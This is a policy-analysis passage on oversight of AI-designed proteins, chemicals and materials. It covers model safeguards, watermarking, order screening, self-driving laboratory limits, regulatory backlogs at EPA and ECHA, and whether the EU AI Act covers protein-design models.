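AI developers have tried several checks at the first two points. The team behind the Evo models left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data so that the models would be poor at designing them. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, programs that detect and block certain biological requests, on their strongest general models. These checks can stop a project earlier than any supplier could. But they work only on the models that have them, and a developer who releases a model for public download can't supervise how people use it.

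They also have to judge intent from a conversation, and in seconds. Experts disagreed even in hindsight about the pathogen requests that Anthropic disclosed.

Tiered access would let vetted users do more. For example, a student might get a protein-design tool without its most sensitive functions, while a vaccine laboratory that had proved its identity and purpose would get all of them. Zakaria and colleagues describe one such early-stage proposal, "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules and checks the user instead of the content. Vetting favours people at well-known institutions, so a tiered system would need a fair route for small companies and researchers in poorer countries.

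The design file could carry evidence of where it came from. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio adjusts some of the amino acids in an AI-designed protein to form a hidden pattern, or watermark, without impairing the protein's function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA supplier with the right key could detect the watermark and check that it matches what the customer has said about the design. If the design tool has good safeguards, the watermark would also give the supplier some assurance that the protein is safe.

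SynthID Bio, a protein watermark, is so far a proof of concept. A watermark identifies a protein's origin but not its effects, so a well-meaning user of a reputable tool could still produce a harmful protein with a valid mark. A missing mark isn't very informative either, since proteins from nature and from most other tools have none. Watermarks could help suppliers process orders from trusted tools faster, leaving more time to check other orders.

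The US government's July 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from review in most cases.

### Orders for chemicals

Sellers of chemicals already check some orders. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments control trade in listed chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them, and other laws cover the ingredients of illegal drugs. EU businesses that sell certain ingredients for explosives must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These controls cover only listed chemicals, so an order for ordinary reagents would not be flagged, even if the customer combined them into an unprecedented molecule.

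The closest equivalent to a DNA order is a custom synthesis order, in which a customer sends a contract laboratory the structure of a molecule to make. The laboratory could run the structure through toxicity models, then choose a hazard band for its own staff and ask the customer for more information if the models predicted that the molecule was toxic. No law seems to require this for molecules that are not on a list.

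ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that Bran and colleagues described in 2024, included a simple form of screening before synthesis. It connected a language model to planning tools and a robotic laboratory, where it made an insect repellent and three catalysts. Before it planned a synthesis, a safety tool compared the target with lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients, looking for close structural relatives as well as exact matches. Another tool checked whether the molecule was a known explosive. Because the screening relied on resemblance to listed hazards, it would have been weakest on dangerous molecules unlike any on the lists.

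Materials are even harder to screen when their ingredients are ordered. A supplier of iron oxide cannot know what the A-Lab will make with it, so any check has to take place in the laboratory.

### Limits inside a self-driving laboratory

The simplest laboratory check is to limit in advance what the software may do. The operator decides which ingredients, quantities, temperatures and host organisms it may use, and the software can choose any experiment within those limits. This is the most practical check for a system that chooses experiments overnight, because nobody has to assess each design. The operator only has to judge whether the worst experiment the limits allow is acceptable.

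The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo and the phage project both worked within such limits, though mostly for other reasons. Neither team had to show an outside reviewer that the limits were tight enough.

Choosing the limits is hard because safe ingredients can make a dangerous mixture. Household bleach and ammonia, for example, give off toxic gas when combined. A laboratory with 50 approved ingredients has 1,225 possible pairs, which software can check against published tables of incompatible chemicals. It also has 19,600 possible combinations of three, which the tables barely cover. Limiting quantities reduces the harm an unexpected product can do, since a gram in a sealed enclosure is usually a nuisance but a kilogram could be an emergency. For organisms, the limits need to apply to the host instead.

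A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of a self-driving laboratory could write one covering the enclosure, the permitted experiments, the conditions under which the software must stop, and what happens if each of these fails. Safety cases suit unclassified inventions because the argument is about the laboratory, so it doesn't need a category for every product.

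The weakness of a safety case is that the operator writes it. A British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A laboratory's safety case would be just as vulnerable to a hazard nobody had imagined. No self-driving laboratory appears to have published a full safety case, so there is no direct evidence of how well the method would work in one.

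Audit trails are much better established. Since 1997 the FDA has required drug companies that keep electronic records to log automatically who created or changed each record and when. A self-driving laboratory already generates most of this information, because the software needs it to choose the next experiment. A complete log would also have to include the version of the AI model, the instructions given to it and any human decision to override a limit.

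Investigators can use a log to find out what the laboratory made and where the samples went, and it could help a court decide who was responsible, but it can't prevent the first accident. The new DNA policy requires records to be kept for at least eight years, which is probably long enough for investigating deliberate misuse but decades too short for a material that might cause a slow-developing cancer.

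### Review at publication

Journals are the last to screen research, usually after the invention has been made, but their review can still stop other people from copying it. The best-known attempt involved two bird flu studies. In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The following March, after seeing revised manuscripts, the advisers recommended publishing both in full, though they were divided over one of them. The papers appeared within months.

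Publishing part of a study seems more workable than publishing all or none of it. In 2025 *Science* published a study by Wittmann and colleagues on how well DNA screening handles AI-designed proteins. The team left its most sensitive data and code out of the paper, and IBBIS decides which researchers may see them. This arrangement protects information only if someone has recognised that it is sensitive.

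Journals could ask whether anyone has checked how new materials and molecules might affect people or ecosystems. Many already require a statement about ethical approval for experiments on animals or humans. A similar statement about hazard would take little effort and would at least record which inventions nobody had tested. It would miss companies that never publish, and it would come late for work posted online before journal publication, as the phage designs were.

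## Who would do the assessing, and could they keep pace?

A hold on an untested invention protects people only if somebody eventually does the assessment. Agencies publish figures on their assessments of new chemicals, so these are the best guide to how many assessments governments can manage. Much less is known about governments' capacity to assess engineered organisms and living materials.

### Two agencies already behind

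According to EPA statistics, the agency has received about 500 submissions on new chemicals a year in recent years. Just over half are applications for exemptions, mostly for chemicals that companies make in small amounts, and these get a shorter review. Beveridge & Diamond reported a backlog of 571 for June 2026, which is more than a year's intake and only slightly smaller than the 584 waiting in January.

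*The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, reports that 453 new chemicals were under EPA review in late May. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council represents chemical makers and campaigns for faster reviews, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found a similar problem. It reported that EPA typically met the deadline less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022. Companies cause some of the delay. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for information or a signature from the company in 136 of the 427 full notices under review.

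This backlog came from the 2016 duty to reach a finding on every notice, which gave EPA more work, and not from a surge of inventions. Companies filed 450 full notices in fiscal year 2017 and only 192 in 2024. The agency still isn't catching up. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 EPA received 154 premanufacture notices, the main kind of full notice, and finished work on 135.

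EPA told GAO that it missed deadlines mainly because it was short of staff and other resources. The agency has since shrunk by nearly 23%, from 16,155 people to 12,448, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). The chemicals office may have been less affected, because it gained scientists from EPA's dissolved research office. But Bergeson & Campbell say that every division of its toxics office lost its director, its deputy director or both in 2025.

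Critics also accuse EPA of approving chemicals too quickly. Two campaign groups sued it in August 2026 for approving two new chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). A mistaken approval would be slow to correct, because reviews of chemicals already on sale are even further behind. EPA was under a court order to finish eleven of those reviews in 2026 and had finished one by the end of June. Companies must tell EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk, but these reports pile up too, and EPA needed a special team to work through more than 3,000 of them.

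The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) mostly checks files after production has started, so a lack of capacity leads to fewer checks rather than longer waits. Registrations of new substances averaged 361 a year from 2021 to 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that ECHA's compliance checks covered 196 substances, old and new, in 2025. The agency sent 208 requests for more data and found 70% of the replies it received that year sufficient.

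At that rate, checking each of the 20,000 or so registered substances once would take about a century. ECHA sensibly started with the substances made in the largest amounts and has finished screening their files. A new substance that sells a few tonnes a year could wait much longer before anyone examines its file closely.

In 2022 Linn Persson and colleagues made a global version of this argument in *Environmental Science & Technology*. They concluded that humanity had left the safe range for "novel entities", which include synthetic chemicals and plastics, because production and releases were growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them. They could not calculate how much of this pollution the planet can tolerate, so they relied partly on the gap between production and assessment. It is better evidence of a shortage of assessors than of damage, since many unassessed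 chemicals are probably harmless.

### If submissions doubled every year

Suppose an agency can decide 500 cases a year and starts with no backlog. It receives 500 cases in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. It keeps up in the first year but falls 500 cases behind in the second and another 1,500 behind in the third. That leaves 2,000 cases waiting, or four years' work. If submissions stay at 2,000 a year, the wait grows by three years every year.

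Doubling the staff from the start would cut the backlog to 1,000 cases, or one year's work for the larger staff. The agency could also save effort in three ways:

- **AI assistance.** Software shortens every review by 30%.
- **Grouping.** Half the cases fall into groups of ten similar products, and reviewing a group takes as much work as two ordinary reviews.
- **Triage.** Every case gets a quick check that takes a tenth of the work of a full review, and only 30% go on to a full review.

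| Method, with the original staff | Cases waiting after three years | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every case | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| AI assistance | 1,571 | 2.2 |
| Grouping | 1,333 | 1.6 |
| Triage | 300 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Triage helps most because most cases never get a full review, but this also means that hazards missed by the quick check may go undetected. If 100 of the 2,000 cases in the third year are hazardous and the quick check wrongly clears a tenth of them, ten hazardous products go on sale without a full review. Even with all three methods, the agency would fall behind again if submissions doubled to 4,000.

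These figures are invented, and neither EPA nor ECHA has seen anything like this growth. Automated laboratories could cause it only if companies wanted to sell far more of what the laboratories make. The example also assumes that half the cases have close relatives. Unprecedented materials can't be grouped with anything, and they probably take more work to review than average.

### Grouping in practice

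EPA tried something similar in 2025. It had 79 stalled applications for the low-volume exemption, which lets a company make up to 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year under restrictions. Staff grouped the chemicals by shared features, such as similar uses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* (2025), staff finished risk evaluations for those 79 and 27 others in April and May, or 53 a month. In the previous six months, EPA had averaged 14 risk assessments a month for exemption applications.

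Grouping accounts for only part of the improvement. EPA also had its specialists work on each application simultaneously rather than in sequence, appointed team leaders, and began asking companies about apparent typos immediately. It did not disclose how many applications it had granted. Kyla Bennett of the campaign group PEER said she would doubt the reviews if EPA had granted every application, and noted that it had previously approved more than 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, through the same exemption.

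The large improvement has not extended to full notices, most of which were still overdue a year later. According to its guide to new-chemical reviews, EPA has shared approaches for a few chemical families, including biofuels and mixed metal oxides. The approach for oxides could cover some of the powders that a laboratory like the A-Lab makes.

EPA also sorts chemicals by purpose, and says that since 29 September 2025 it has given priority to those for data centres and their components. This helps an industry the government favours, but does not direct reviewers towards the most hazardous chemicals. With a fixed workforce, it also makes other applicants wait longer.

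### AI as a reviewer

EPA hopes software will do more of the work of reviewing chemicals. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes a planned "AI Chemist Assistant" that would search for data on a chemical and its relatives, which could save hundreds of staff hours per review, and another planned tool that would summarise scientific studies. EPA listed 103 AI projects of all kinds in August 2025, up from 17 in late 2024. Its policy forbids staff to rely on an AI answer without thorough verification.

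No agency appears to have published measurements of how much time AI saves in chemical reviews or how often it makes mistakes. EPA already uses AI to sort and summarise thousands of public comments on proposed rules, which used to take months, but a mistake in that work is less serious than a missed toxic effect. FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, had cited studies that did not exist. Checking every citation could take up much of the time the software saves.

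EPA's inspector general wants the agency to test AI tools before using them, monitor them afterwards, and give people a way to appeal if an AI-assisted decision harms them. For chemical review, a good test would be to run the software on old cases with known outcomes, including some that reviewers got wrong. The test set would need many unusual chemicals, because toxicity models do worst on those.

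Faster searching also does little for a substance that nobody has studied. Bhavik Bakshi, an engineer at Arizona State University, told Borst that major gaps remain in the data. His team was building an open model of the American chemicals industry with EPA money until its grant was cancelled. Companies hold other useful data as trade secrets. AI is likely to help most with ordinary chemicals that have well-studied relatives, which would at least give reviewers more time for the unusual ones.

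### Does AI law cover a protein-design model?

Product law applies when someone makes or sells an invention, but a law on AI could apply earlier, to the software that designs the invention. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act follows the structure of Europe's product-safety rules. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the models that design proteins and genomes.

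The dispute is about ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence or shape, or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download. The Act's strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce dangers such as help with making biological weapons. A model must count as general-purpose to fall into this tier.

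The Act requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" and to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", without specifying whether many tasks within one science are enough. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, which are not among those outputs.

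Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways to bring the largest version of ESM3 under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could accept protein sequences as a language, since its guidelines do not say that the language must be human. It could also use an exception in the guidelines for models that are unusually general but do not meet the usual test. Hopkins thinks the Act's research exemption would not cover the model, because it is not solely for scientific research.

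Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the same result but find the first reading hard to defend. The guidelines justify the language test by what people use language for, such as communicating and reasoning, and exclude models trained specifically on "physical systems". But the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider when judging systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

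The amount of computing matters too, and the sources disagree about it. Hopkins attributes 10²⁴ operations to the largest version of ESM3, while Qureshi and colleagues attribute about the same number to the smallest. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or unit of training data. This gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest version, based on its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues cite. That is well below the threshold, so Hopkins is probably right, and the free version would fail the computing test even if proteins counted as language. It might still count as a general model under the Act's preamble, which includes models with at least a billion parameters if developers trained them on enough data in a certain way.

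Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act, which would be quickest, or rewrite its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, or put biological models under other laws, such as export controls. Qureshi and colleagues prefer a designation followed by new guidelines. This order seems best, because without new guidelines companies would have to guess which model the Commission would designate next.

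Large chatbots already face these duties because of biological risks, so it is odd to exempt models such as ESM3 from even assessing those risks because they generate proteins instead of text. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge research that doubts whether current biological tools add much to the real risk of an attack, and their own ratings of ESM3 are subjective. Regulation could also burden developers whose models mostly help medicine.

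Even if the Act covered ESM3, its provider would mainly have to consider misuse and large-scale harm, and would not have to test every protein that a well-meaning customer designs. There would still be no data on an unusual enzyme for a washing powder when it came under product law, and someone at a chemicals agency would have to assess it.

### A single agency, safer laboratories or an early warning

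Some reformers want a single American agency for biological risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the government waits for something to go wrong and then gives the job to whichever agency is convenient. Each agency looks only for problems its existing tools can handle. In 2025, the biotechnology commission NSCEB unanimously recommended consolidation. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require the White House to plan the consolidation.

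The federation claims that such an agency would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months, whereas basic oversight has taken two decades. That is a guess, because much of the delay came from disagreement over whether to regulate at all, which a new agency would also have faced. Consolidation would help more with products that no agency is now responsible for, such as clothing with edited microbes. It would not help with a new nanomaterial or catalyst, and a merger could distract reviewers for years.

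GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI policy, starts with laboratories. It argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, since AI may bring in hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Its four priorities are:

1. Require proof of biosafety before giving users access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.
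2. Set up a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
3. Have insurers, funders and investors check safety standards.
4. Write containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which experiments must stop for review.

The last two fit automated science particularly well, because nobody has to classify an organism before checking the laboratory's seals or stop button. A register would also give insurers some of the loss records they lack. But laboratories may hide accidents if they could lose a grant or their insurance by reporting them, so the register would need to protect those who report honestly. Chemistry and materials laboratories would need their own standards.

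A horizon-scanning unit would be cheaper than a new agency. Its staff would look for technologies that existing rules will fit badly and warn the agencies concerned. Europe's early warning system for drugs, which helped Britain act early on some of the orphines, shows that this can work. But that system can draw on analysis of seized samples. A unit looking for unfamiliar hazards would have to rely mostly on papers, patents and conversations with scientists, and it would need people from several fields to notice something like the danger of mirror bacteria.

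The interagency group on AI and biology announced in July 2026 is closest to this model, but it can help only if another agency acts on its warnings. Publishing those warnings with a deadline for the responsible agency to reply would make the group more useful at little cost.

### Across borders

Any national system can miss work done in other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, not by a list of organisms, so it can cover new organisms. But it has no inspectors, and talks on verifying compliance collapsed in 2001. It also applies only to weapons, so it would not cover an accident in a peaceful self-driving laboratory.

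International classifications are slow because countries must agree on them and then adopt them separately. The UN revises its chemical classification system every two years. When the United States updated its workplace rule in 2024, it mainly followed the 2017 edition, although the UN had published three more by then. Countries could share test data sooner than they could agree on new classes. Britain runs a separate chemicals system without this sharing. Its regulator checked 51 files on novel substances between 2021 and 2025, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, and some of that work may repeat what ECHA does for the same substances.

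The American Chemistry Council says that slow reviews push companies to develop new chemicals abroad. The fall in American notices since 2016 is consistent with that claim, but companies could also be filing fewer speculative notices or inventing less. Economists have generally found that environmental rules have a modest effect on where companies build factories, since wages, energy and customers usually matter more. Automated research may move more easily than factories, because a customer can send a design to a robotic laboratory in another country without building anything there.

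Large markets have some protection against this. European rules apply to imports, so a company that moves production to a lenient country must still supply data to sell in Europe. ChemRadar reports that importers and representatives of foreign manufacturers account for 81% of recent registrations. Import rules would not stop an organism that escaped from a foreign laboratory, so for living things, shared containment standards matter more than shared product rules.

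### Would a new body know any more?

The strongest reason to doubt new institutions is that most of them would work from the same incomplete data. A second committee can't determine whether a spore survives in soil if the file has no data on it. It can add forms, meetings and chances for responsibility to change hands, which delayed the engineered mosquito in the United States. EPA's inspector general warns that reorganisation also loses knowledge staff have built up over years.

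Supporters can reply that some bodies do produce knowledge. The EU's drugs agency sends reference samples to laboratories, which helps them identify drugs they would otherwise miss. An accident register would collect facts that nobody now collects, and a team with a testing budget could study the few inventions that are both unusual and hard to recall. A single agency could also remove steps if it replaced existing reviews instead of adding to them.

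The objection therefore counts heavily against committees that only coordinate, and much less against bodies that run tests or take over decisions no one is responsible for. For ordinary chemicals, what's lacking is mainly reviewers, and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of toxicologists. Paying for the existing reviewers is a more urgent problem. EPA's authority to charge companies for reviews expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).
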